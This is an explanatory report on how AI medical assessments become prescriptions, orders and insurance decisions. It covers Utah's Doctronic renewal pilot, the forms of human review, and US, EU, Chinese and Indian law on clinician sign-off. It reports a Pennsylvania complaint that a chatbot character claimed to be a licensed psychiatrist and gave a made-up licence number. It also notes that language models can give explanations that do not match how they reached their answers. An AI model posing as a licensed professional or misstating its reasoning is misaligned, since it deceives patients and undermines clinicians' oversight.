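# Human sign-off on AI medical decisions: prescribing, insurance review and what happens when the requirement is relaxed

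## How an AI health assessment becomes a prescription, an order or a payment

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can now interview a patient, suggest a diagnosis and draft a prescription. Its output doesn't affect the patient's care until it becomes an order, which is an instruction that a pharmacy, laboratory or hospital department will carry out. In most places only a licensed professional may issue an order, so a doctor or other qualified clinician reads the output and approves or rejects it. A licensed person's approval of a single AI output before it takes effect is called sign-off. There is a similar step when an insurer decides whether to pay.

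A prescription involves three parties. The prescriber, who in the United States is usually a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant, chooses the treatment and is responsible for it. The pharmacist checks the prescription and dispenses the medicine. The insurer decides whether to pay, usually through a pharmacy benefit manager, a company that runs its drug coverage. Surescripts, an American company that runs an electronic prescription network, defines a prescription as the specification of a therapy, sent by the person who decides on the therapy to the person who dispenses it. Much of the dispute over AI is about who or what may send the prescription.

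### One renewal, step by step

A hypothetical 41-year-old woman in Utah takes lisinopril once a day for high blood pressure. She has run out of pills, and her prescription has no refills left. She needs a renewal, which is a further supply of a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. An initial prescription, a patient's first for a particular medicine and condition, would also require someone to make the diagnosis.

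Without AI, a patient who needs a renewal asks her pharmacy, and the pharmacy's computer sends a request to her doctor's office. AHRQ's *Scenario*, a workflow chart from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, shows what happens next. The office software tries to match the request to a patient of the clinic. If it finds no clean match, the request goes to the prescriber's task list with the patient's details blank. Staff then compare the request with a written protocol. If it fits, they approve the renewal and the doctor doesn't have to look at it. If it doesn't, the prescriber checks the last visit, laboratory results, current medicines and insurance coverage, then approves the request, declines it or changes the drug. The ordinary practice to which people compare AI therefore already includes renewals that no doctor has read.

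In Utah, she can also seek an AI prescription renewal from a company named Doctronic. It offers the service under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state agrees not to enforce specified laws against an AI pilot that meets set conditions. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), contains a detailed, step-by-step protocol.

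She opens a web page, creates an account and verifies her identity through an outside company. She then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the picture and compares the name with her verified identity. If it can't read the label, or the names differ, the process ends with a message that it cannot help and an email address for technical support.

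The service then queries Surescripts for her latest prescriptions. If it finds a newer one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the chatbot asks her about eight topics: the exact medicine and how she takes it, why she takes it, whether it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illness and blood tests, allergies, and current symptoms. Apart from the label and the Surescripts data, all of this information is self-reported. If a nurse measured her blood pressure in the spring, the software has the reading only if she remembers it or the service has obtained her clinic's file.

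The software makes its assessment by comparing her answers with clinical guidelines. It can either find a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal appropriate or pass the case to a doctor. It can't raise the dose, switch her to another drug or start a new one. The medicine must also be on the formulary, the list of medicines that a programme may prescribe or renew. Doctronic's formulary includes lisinopril but excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people misuse them.

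Given the same answers, a general-purpose chatbot could also tell her that a renewal looks reasonable, or that her dizziness needs a doctor's attention, and the advice might be good. But it has no licence or authority to place an order, and a pharmacy would have no prescriber's name to fill the prescription under. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), describes American states as willing to let AI support care, and sometimes deliver it, while expecting licensed humans to remain accountable.

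Authorization turns the recommendation into an order. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription from the state's pilots is issued under a physician's licence and NPI, the national number that identifies an American clinician on prescriptions and bills. In the first stage of the Doctronic pilot, a physician also reads each case before the order is sent and judges whether the renewal is appropriate, whether the history is accurate, how well the software screened for interactions and how sound its reasoning was. A physician who disagrees stops the renewal. The Hungarian news site Origo reported in October 2026 that a doctor still had to approve every renewal (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*).

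The order then travels electronically. IEEE's *Electronic medical prescriptions* divides the system into three layers: the screen on which a prescriber enters the order, the network that routes it, and the pharmacy's receiving system. Most American e-prescribing traffic goes through Surescripts. According to Surescripts' *E-Prescribing Message Flows*, the network first validates the message. If it finds a fault, it returns an error to the sender and the process ends. Otherwise it forwards the message to the pharmacy's system, which validates it again and returns a confirmation or an error. Neither check assesses the medical judgement behind the order, so a well-formed order for a medicine the patient should no longer take will normally go through.

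The pharmacist is the next person who can catch such an order. Pharmacists check the drug, dose and instructions against the pharmacy's information about the patient and can send the prescriber a question if they have any doubt, according to EBSCO's reference entry on electronic prescribing. Under the Doctronic agreement, the order is marked as AI-generated, and the pharmacist may refer it to one of the company's physicians. In an emergency, Utah also allows pharmacists to supply 30 days of a non-controlled medicine, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization, if the patient is using the medicine and the pharmacy has it on file. Most states have a similar rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

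Meanwhile, the pharmacy sends a claim to the insurer. According to KFF's *Insurance Coverage of OTC Oral Contraceptives*, staff enter the patient's insurance, the drug and the prescriber's NPI, and the claim passes through a "switch", a relay that directs it to the right pharmacy benefit manager. The benefit manager's computer compares the claim with her coverage. If the claim is rejected, the insurer doesn't pay, but the prescription remains valid and she could still buy the tablets herself. Prescribers can avoid some of these rejections because, according to Medicare's guide *Electronic prescribing*, their software often shows which drugs a patient's insurance covers before they send the prescription.

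Finally, the pharmacist dispenses the tablets and the pharmacy's system records the fill. An order for a blood test or scan follows much the same course, but goes to a laboratory or imaging department instead of a pharmacy.

### Dispensing records and health records

The pharmacy's record of this fill may be one of the few facts about the patient that the next renewal service can look up. Surescripts (2015) said its pharmacy records routinely identify the patient, pharmacy and prescriber, and include the drug, quantity, days' supply, dates written and filled, and number of refills originally authorized. The data come from pharmacies and paid insurance claims. Surescripts acknowledged that the data have gaps because some pharmacies and insurers contribute nothing and over-the-counter products bought with cash are not recorded. Ibuprofen, which can raise blood pressure, is often bought this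 way.

An electronic health record (EHR) is the patient's clinical file, with notes, test results, diagnoses and medicines. We can use the Utah office's memorandum and the Surescripts list to set out what a person deciding on the lisinopril renewal would learn from each.

| Question | Dispensing record | Full EHR |
|---|---|---|
| Has she been collecting her tablets? | Dates, quantities and days' supply | Often only what a clinician prescribed |
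| Is her blood pressure under control? | Nothing | Readings from past visits |
| Are her kidneys working normally? | Nothing | Creatinine and electrolyte results over time |
| Is she pregnant, or newly ill? | At most a hint from other medicines | Diagnoses and visit notes |
| Did another doctor stop the drug? | The old prescription may still look active | Specialist letters and discharge summaries |

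The first row favours the dispensing record. Surescripts' *Get a complete, accurate patient medication list* promotes this advantage, contrasting medicines that a patient has actually bought with the lists in EHRs. The other rows matter more for this patient. Lisinopril leaves the body through the kidneys and can harm a foetus, so a pregnancy or a change in kidney function that appears only in the EHR could make last year's correct prescription wrong today. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told a reporter in a story carried by KSL that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in a letter to the state that people who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years.

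The Utah office countered in its memorandum that an EHR is not the standard for other renewals. It said that covering doctors work through queues of requests with limited attention to recent tests, telehealth companies renew medicines for strangers, and pharmacists give emergency refills from dispensing history alone. This fairly describes much of practice, although the office acknowledged that there are few national data on how closely clinicians look at each renewal. The comparison's main weakness, which the office also conceded, is that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her, while a record built up over years is most informative for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure.

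The office concluded that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their EHR or accept a free telehealth visit, but should not require either, partly because the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which lists creatinine as a relevant test for metformin and for blood-pressure drugs cleared by the kidneys. Metformin and lisinopril were both on the list attached to the agreement. So was chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug, for which the office proposed a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90. The narrow formulary lowers the risk, but the missing information is still relevant.

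### Where a person enters the chain

The steps above stay the same whether or not a doctor reads the case. A licensed person may look at it at different points, or not at all.

Under sign-off, the lisinopril order doesn't reach the pharmacy until a physician has read the interview and the recommendation and approved it. If the physician notices that the patient mentioned fainting, the patient gets a call instead of the tablets. Sign-off causes delay and takes a physician's time in every case, including the many that turn out to be routine.

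In retrospective review, a licensed person checks the AI's decisions after they have taken effect. If the AI overlooks fainting recorded in a patient's file and prescribes tablets, the order reaches the pharmacy within minutes and she collects them that afternoon. A physician reads the same file later. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician does this weekly in the second stage of a Utah pilot for acne medicines. A reviewer who notices the fainting can cancel the prescription and telephone the patient, but she may already have taken several doses. The review can limit harm to her and prevent the same mistake with later patients.

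With sampling review, a licensed person checks only a stated share of the decisions. The Doctronic agreement sets that share at 5–10% of renewals each month once the earlier stages are over. If the service handles 1,000 renewals in a month and gets five wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the errors, and a 5% sample has about a 23% chance. Sampling will reveal a common fault fairly soon, but rare faults can go unseen for months. It offers little protection to the individual patient, because most cases are never reviewed.

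Escalation differs in that the software selects which cases to pass to a clinician instead of deciding them itself. For example, a doctor takes over if the patient reports dizziness on standing, or if Surescripts returns a newer prescription at a different dose. In the Utah pilots, the patient can also ask for a doctor, and the pharmacist can call one in. The advantage of escalation is that it directs doctors' time to cases where the software detects a problem. But a case that the software wrongly classifies as routine does not trigger it, so escalation usually operates alongside one of the other forms of review.

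In autonomous operation, the AI's decision takes effect without a person approving that case. An autonomous system can still have retrospective or sampling review, because both happen afterwards. A patient renewing a prescription would have the same experience on the day with or without a later check. They would answer questions, a message would go to the pharmacy, and they would get their tablets. A pharmacist would still handle the order before the patient received the medicine.

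A physician's name on the label does not show which of these arrangements applied. The Utah office counts a refill as signed and approved whether a physician approved it directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system. The Doctronic agreement provides for a named prescriber who relies on the software and has no direct contact with the patient. This resembles the clinic protocol under which office staff approve renewals, because in both arrangements the physician has approved a rule for handling cases. Sign-off in the strict sense means approving each case.

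### The parallel chain for a payment

Prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment, follows a separate process. Suppose the woman's doctor wants to move her to a more expensive medicine. The doctor's office sends the insurer a request with her diagnosis, earlier treatments and test results, and software at the insurer or its benefit manager compares these with written criteria. If they match, the request can be approved with no person involved. RxAlmanac, an unsigned website whose figures need confirmation elsewhere, lists a median approval time of 18 seconds for one automated service and a fully automated approval rate of 34%. If the criteria don't match or information is missing, the request ordinarily goes to a nurse or doctor working for the insurer, who may ask for more information, approve the request, or issue an adverse determination, which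 is a decision to refuse, reduce or end payment for care. The forms of human review are the same as in prescribing, where an unreviewed approval can give the patient the wrong medicine. In prior authorization, an unreviewed approval mostly costs the insurer money, and the greater risk to the patient is an unreviewed refusal, which can leave her without the treatment unless she appeals or pays for it herself.

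## What the law requires a licensed person to do

Congress and the states wrote most American prescription law before software could interview a patient. Their rules specify who may prescribe a medicine but are much less specific about what that person must read first, or for how long. Licensing boards and courts mostly judge this afterwards, by comparing the doctor's conduct with what careful colleagues would have done. A doctor who only glances at an AI-drafted prescription before signing it may therefore satisfy the rule about who must sign and still face discipline for poor care.

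### The federal prescription rule

The basic federal rule is in *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, 21 U.S.C. § 353(b). It covers drugs that are unsafe to use except under the supervision of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A pharmacist may dispense such a drug only on that practitioner's written prescription, on an oral prescription that the pharmacist promptly writes down, or as a refill that the prescriber has authorized. Dispensing it any other way makes the drug misbranded, which violates federal drug law.

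States license prescribers, and no state licenses software to prescribe. Utah's agreements suspend enforcement of some state laws but, as the law firm Holland & Knight points out, they do not license the AI or waive federal law. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill in Congress, would let software qualify as a practitioner.

Section 353(b), the federal rule, requires a licensed practitioner to authorize the order, but it does not require the practitioner to examine the patient, open a file or consider each supply separately. It expressly allows one decision to cover several supplies. If the woman's doctor had written her lisinopril prescription with three refills, a pharmacist could have dispensed the drug four times without anyone reconsidering the prescription. Any duty to review each case therefore has to come from another source.

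The law's wording can be read either way on whether a physician can be the source of a prescription without seeing the case. A physician might, for example, approve a protocol that software then applies to a patient the physician has never heard of. Supporters can point out that office staff already approve renewals this way. Opponents can reply that the drug needs a prescription because it is unsafe without a practitioner's supervision, and that supervising a patient means knowing something about them.

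Read literally, the paragraph has no exception for pharmacists' emergency refills, but most states allow them. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also remove a drug from the rule when a prescription isn't needed to protect public health. Patients could then buy it over the counter without anyone's sign-off.

The pharmacist has a separate duty to check the prescription, mostly under state pharmacy law. A 1990 federal statute also requires states to provide for a review before a pharmacy fills a prescription for a patient on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The review covers duplicate treatments, interactions, wrong doses, allergies and illnesses that make the drug unsafe. During the review, a pharmacist could catch an interaction between lisinopril and a potassium supplement listed in the patient's file.

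### Stricter rules for controlled substances

Federal law divides controlled substances into numbered schedules. Schedule II, the strictest that allows ordinary prescribing, includes strong opioids and stimulants. *21 USC 829* requires a practitioner's written prescription for these drugs except in emergencies and prohibits refills, so the prescriber has to issue a new prescription each time one runs out.

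A court opinion published by Justia quotes the Controlled Substances Act's broad definition of a practitioner, which includes physicians, pharmacies, hospitals and any "other person" whom the federal government or a state permits to handle these drugs in professional practice. But a hospital can't write a prescription, because the rule quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Thomas W. Moore, Jr., Appellant* (1975) requires that a prescription be "issued for a legitimate medical purpose by an individual practitioner" in the usual course of professional practice. The Supreme Court later reversed that decision, but the rule remains in force.

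A signature alone doesn't satisfy this rule. In the opinion on Justia, the judges held that a doctor who acts outside the course of professional practice is no longer a practitioner under the Act and can be criminally prosecuted. A doctor who signed hundreds of AI-drafted opioid prescriptions without reading them would risk prosecution. Since the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Ruan v. United States*, however, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew or intended that the prescribing was unauthorized.

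According to a pharmacy-law textbook distributed by Skyscape, a secretary or other agent may prepare a controlled-substance prescription for the practitioner to sign, and an employee may pass it on to the pharmacist. The practitioner may not delegate the decision to prescribe to an agent who has no prescribing authority under state law. By analogy, a program could draft the order but not issue it. Pharmacists who telephone for a refill often find it hard to tell whether the practitioner has authorized it, according to the same textbook.

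Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid controlled-substance prescription faces the same penalties as the person who issued it. Lawyers call this "corresponding responsibility". It gives pharmacists a strong reason to question an odd dose or a suspicious pattern, but much less reason to question an ordinary-looking order under a real doctor's name, even if the doctor never read it.

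Federal law is most detailed about what clinicians must do when the patient is remote. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires an in-person examination before anyone prescribes a controlled substance over the internet. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), a final rule published on December 2 and effective from January 1, 2027, creates a permanent exception to this requirement. Clinicians with a standard special registration may prescribe drugs in Schedules III to V to patients they have never met in person, and those in certain specialties, such as psychiatry, may obtain an advanced registration that adds Schedule II.

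According to the National Law Review's *Drug Enforcement Administration Finalizes Long-Awaited Telemedicine Prescribing of Controlled Substances Rule* (2026), to prescribe controlled substances by telemedicine, a clinician must hold a live audio-video encounter (with a narrow audio-only exception for treating opioid addiction), check photo identification, search state prescription databases, and keep a record of the encounter. A chatbot interview that a doctor reads later wouldn't qualify as a live encounter, however thorough it was.

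The requirement has large gaps, though. According to the National Law Review's *DEA Special Registration for Telemedicine Rule* (2026), it doesn't apply if the practitioner has ever examined the patient in person, and the agency requires no further visits after that. Until August 15, 2027, any practitioner registered with the agency may also prescribe by live video without the new registration. Psychiatric Times' *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency dropped its proposal for a separate registration for telemedicine platforms. The duties therefore fall on clinicians and pharmacies, and the company that designs the workflow has no registration that the agency could revoke.

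### State licensing and unlicensed practice

Every state has a medical practice act that makes it an offence to diagnose or treat patients without a licence. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) states that, under the state's act, only a licensed "natural person" may practise medicine and AI may not diagnose or treat patients. A company therefore cannot obtain a medical licence for its software.

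California physicians may use AI, and they don't have to see the patient in person or in real time if remote care meets the standard of care. That standard is the skill and care that reasonably careful physicians would show in similar circumstances. The state also requires an "appropriate prior examination" and a medical reason before a doctor prescribes. A doctor who reads a chatbot's interview an hour after it ends could meet all of these requirements for a routine lisinopril renewal, but probably not for a patient who reported fainting.

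The duty to read the case comes largely from the standard of care, so a board can punish careless approval without any rule on AI. But the standard depends on what careful physicians do. If most of them come to approve routine renewals in batches after a quick look, it will be harder to show that any one of them was careless.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint on May 1, 2026 that was the first by a state medical board to accuse an AI chatbot of practising medicine without authorization. The complaint is against Character Technologies, whose users talk to invented characters. The board alleges that one character, "Emilie", claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and offered to carry out psychiatric assessments. The company replies that its characters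 are fictional and that the platform carries disclaimers.

Many states prohibit people from merely presenting themselves as doctors, and Emilie's alleged licence number fits that offence well. A win for the board on that ground would leave open whether software is doing the doctor's work when a service tells patients they are talking to software and sends its orders under a real physician's name. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that in many states offering a diagnosis or recommending treatment may be enough for unlicensed practice. It also warns that human review may not protect the company if it is nominal, delayed or unable to change the recommendation. This is the firm's advice to its clients, and the Pennsylvania complaint doesn't test it.

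A 2024 California law gives clinics a smaller incentive to have AI-written messages reviewed. The law, summarized in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*, requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed provider has reviewed them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends the ban on misleading professional titles to AI.

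### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives developers a bigger reason to keep a clinician. The agency regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be one. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a patient's care. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

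- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
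- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the recommendation.

Removing the doctor from a prescription renewal program can change the program's legal status even if the model stays the same. A version that recommends a renewal to the doctor, and shows that the patient's lisinopril dose is unchanged, that her last creatinine result was normal and that a named guideline supports continuing the drug, has a good chance of meeting all four conditions. A version that uses the same model and facts but sends its conclusion to the patient or straight to the pharmacy fails the third condition, because no health care professional receives the recommendation. It can't use the exclusion, so its developer may have to seek FDA authorization before selling it, with the evidence and expense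 that involves.

Software can fail these conditions even when a doctor reviews its output. Software that scores a photograph of a patient's skin is likely to fail the first condition, however carefully a dermatologist checks the score, because it analyses an image for a medical purpose. The FDA's guidance also treats software for time-critical decisions as failing the fourth, because a clinician who has to act within minutes can't realistically work through the reasoning.

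The agency revised that guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The 2022 version had pushed developers towards offering a list of options, partly out of concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under the revision, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense for many renewals, where artificial alternatives would only waste the doctor's time. It also makes it easier to build software that shows the doctor one recommendation and a single button to approve it.

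The fourth condition concerns what the clinician is able to do, so a developer can meet it by displaying the patient's data, the sources and a plain account of how the software works. The condition doesn't require a doctor to open that display, and the FDA regulates the product rather than the doctor's practice. Large language models, the type of AI behind most chatbots, can also produce a fluent explanation that doesn't match how they reached their answer. A doctor can check the cited creatinine result against the record, but can't check the model's reasoning in the same way. The test therefore gives companies a strong incentive to include a clinician who could disagree, but a weaker incentive to make sure that the clinician has time to do so.

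### California's AB 1979

California has tried to regulate the clinician's role itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979 on September 30, 2026, effective January 1, 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), has two main provisions on clinical care.

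Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI decision support informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. They may still automate reminders, appointment booking and other work that needs no professional judgment.

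The first duty falls on employers, who must take reasonable steps so that licensed providers can exercise independent judgment. Legal commentary from Holland & Knight overstates this duty by describing the law as requiring the providers themselves to exercise that judgment. A hospital that gives its doctors an override button, trains them to use it and doesn't penalize them for doing so could plausibly argue that it has complied, even if a particular doctor accepts every recommendation.

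That difference came from months of amendments to a bill that was far stricter at first. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes a March draft that barred these organizations from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment. The California Hospital Association, which represents nearly 400 hospitals and health systems, objected that the draft would prohibit AI tools even where licensed professionals kept full authority over decisions. The Medical Board of California described another early version that prohibited AI from replacing professional judgment, and recorded that the legislature changed it after significant opposition.

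| Version | What it required of clinical decisions |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | No AI for any activity that requires professional judgment |
| April 2026 | No decision based solely on AI output, and a professional "exercises" independent judgment when reviewing and approving it |
| June 2026 | The same rule against relying solely on AI, but the professional only "retains the ability" to exercise judgment |
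| July 2026 | Reasonable steps to preserve that ability, plus a ban on AI performing licensed functions independently |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The July duties, with a narrower definition of decision support |

The official digests collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show the change of verb in June. The July amendments, which mattered more, deleted the rule against decisions based solely on AI output and the reference to "reviewing and approving" a clinical decision, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) explains. The April draft had come close to defining sign-off, but the enacted law does not define it.

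Suppose a clinic's software drafts 60 prescription renewals overnight, and a physician ticks "select all" and approves them in ten seconds. Under the April draft this would have been hard to defend, because the physician had exercised no judgment and the decisions rested solely on the software. Under the enacted law the clinic can argue that the physician was free to open any file, and that the AI didn't act independently because nothing reached a pharmacy until a doctor approved it. The state could answer that a doctor who reads nothing leaves the software to perform the function alone. Both arguments are possible because the law doesn't define "independently", "reasonable steps" or "independent professional judgment".

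The law also sets no limit on batch approval, no minimum review time and no duty to record how often clinicians reject the AI's advice. There is a fair case against a minimum time, because twenty seconds may be plenty for an unchanged dose with recent normal tests, while five minutes could be too little for a patient with kidney disease and nine other medicines. Opponents of the bill already considered it too rigid for tools that clinics have used for years. But a record of approval times and rejections would let clinicians decide how long to spend and still help an investigator tell whether they had reviewed the advice or just clicked to approve it. Without such a record, a regulator has to rely on the older duties to meet the standard of care and conduct an appropriate prior examination, and will probably check whether clinicians met them only after something has gone wrong.

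The law is clearer about removing the doctor altogether. If software in a California clinic issued a prescription renewal and a physician looked at it a week later, the most natural reading is that the AI performed a licensed function independently. Neither retrospective review nor sampling review would fix this, because both happen after the renewal is issued. A clinic might argue that its physician had approved the protocol in advance, but that would rely on an untested reading of a new statute.

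Enforcement is uneven. The organization has the duty to preserve judgment, and it also decides how many cases a doctor must clear in an hour. Yet the enacted text omits the July draft's specific enforcement clauses for health facilities and clinics. The remaining means of enforcement are the medical boards' jurisdiction over physicians, injunctions where a violation amounts to unlicensed practice, and any other remedies regulators already have. AB 1979 treats companies that offer health chatbots directly to consumers as health care providers only for purposes of medical confidentiality.

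The governor vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have helped clinicians who want to reject an AI's recommendation. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the bill would have let them complain to the state's Labor Commissioner about retaliation. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. Under AB 1979 alone, a doctor who slows the queue by rejecting recommendations is protected from punishment only if a court counts that protection among the employer's "reasonable steps".

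State and federal rules on insurers' use of AI are separate from all of this.

### The European Union, China and India

European law also reserves prescribing for people. Under Directive 2011/24/EU, which governs cross-border care, a prescription must come from a member of a regulated health profession who is entitled under national law to issue it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

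Those duties are more specific than California's, but they don't require sign-off on each case either. Article 14 does require two people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. The law has no equivalent rule for a diagnosis or a prescription.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical AI. Under a July 2026 amendment, the Act's duties for high-risk AI start on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including emergency patient triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 that these duties should not apply directly to medical devices, so Article 14 may end up covering less of medicine than its wording suggests.

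The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, gives developers less incentive than US rules do to keep a doctor involved. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess the manufacturer before software in any of these classes goes on sale. The regulation has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review, so the renewal program that might escape FDA regulation by showing its evidence to a physician would still be a medical device in Germany or France.

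China has a more direct prohibition. The National Health Commission's 2022 trial rules on internet diagnosis and treatment require the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally. They also forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically or to replace the doctor during the consultation. Taken literally, the ban on generating prescriptions could cover an AI draft that a doctor later reads and signs, which American law plainly allows. It could also be read more narrowly, as covering only prescriptions that no doctor has considered.

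India's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020) allow AI to help a registered doctor evaluate, diagnose and manage a case, but not to counsel patients or prescribe. The doctor must deliver the final prescription or advice directly. An Indian version of the lisinopril service could therefore collect the woman's history and prepare a recommendation for the doctor, who would then have to deal with her directly. The guidelines set no minimum time for that contact.

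## Why institutions want a person to sign: the arguments

Hospitals, insurers and regulators also have reasons to want a clinician's signature besides obeying the law. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine purposes for putting a person into an automated decision, from correcting mistakes to preserving jobs, and complain that policymakers rarely say which one they intend. Without knowing the purpose, nobody can tell whether the person is serving it. A physician who never changes an AI's output is probably failing to catch errors, but may still meet the hospital's needs if it wanted a clinician's name for billing.

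### Catching errors

The most obvious reason is that a second look may catch a mistake. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and to start taking their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong when no one reviewed them, and 44% when a person did. The reviewers still approved many false accusations, and they may have had different kinds of cases, so review may not explain the whole difference.

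A second reader can only correct mistakes that they would not make themselves. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, illustrate this with an invented audit of 1,000 cases. The AI is wrong in 75 of them, a clinician working alone is wrong in 95, and both are wrong in 15, so the clinician could correct at most 60 of the AI's errors. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about seven cases, but an unusual case of a disease can mislead both. Amoei and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no one has published such a count for clinicians and a language model on a hospital's own cases.

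Even that ceiling assumes that the clinician forms a separate opinion. Sign-off discourages this because the AI's answer is already on the screen. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. That would make the second opinion more independent, but the clinician would then do most of the work the software was supposed to save.

### Information the software doesn't have

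A doctor can use information that the software may not have. She can examine a patient, notice that he is out of breath after walking from the waiting room, or remember that his wife, who used to sort his pills, has died. Crootof and colleagues describe software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust it. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes software that recommends insulin based on a patient's coded records, but a clinician might decide otherwise after talking to the patient.

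This is a good argument for having a doctor examine or talk to the patient, but sign-off often involves neither. A physician who has never met the woman renewing her lisinopril and reads only what the chatbot collected may have no information about her that the software lacks. Lawton and colleagues propose instead that the software predict the results of each treatment and that the doctor and patient use the predictions to decide together. The doctor would then contribute something the software can't, but each decision would take a full consultation.

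Renewals can also prompt patients to see a physician. Physicians use the end of a prescription to check on other health problems, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). This helps patients who can get an appointment, but those who can't may run out of medication.

### Who pays when a patient is hurt

A licensing board can suspend a doctor, a court can order the doctor to pay damages, and insurers have long experience pricing that risk. Boards and courts can't penalize a program itself, although an injured patient can sue the company that made it.

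| Defendant | Usual claim | What the patient must prove | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Malpractice | Care below the standard of comparable physicians, which caused the injury | Showing that the doctor should have distrusted the output for this patient |
| Hospital or clinic | Liability for an employee, or its own negligence | An employee's fault, or poor selection, maintenance or supervision | Many doctors are independent contractors |
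| Developer | Product liability or negligence | A specific defect, or a breach of a duty of care | The model is opaque, and many courts don't treat software as a product |

Malpractice law favours customary treatment. Doctors are normally safe from liability when they prescribe the usual drug, even if the AI correctly recommended a better one. They face more legal risk if they take the AI's advice to prescribe an unusual drug and it harms the patient. This gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, at least until following its advice becomes ordinary practice.

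Claims against developers are harder. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) studied 51 court decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, inside and outside health care. They found that patients struggled when they could show that the software had made an error but not which design fault caused it. Most states also require a patient to identify a reasonable, safer alternative design, which is difficult when the patient can't see how the model works. Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). However, most medical AI devices have reached the market through an easier route that doesn't give the same protection.

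Some claims do get a hearing. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, which Mello and Guha discuss, the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The patient could point to a particular design fault.

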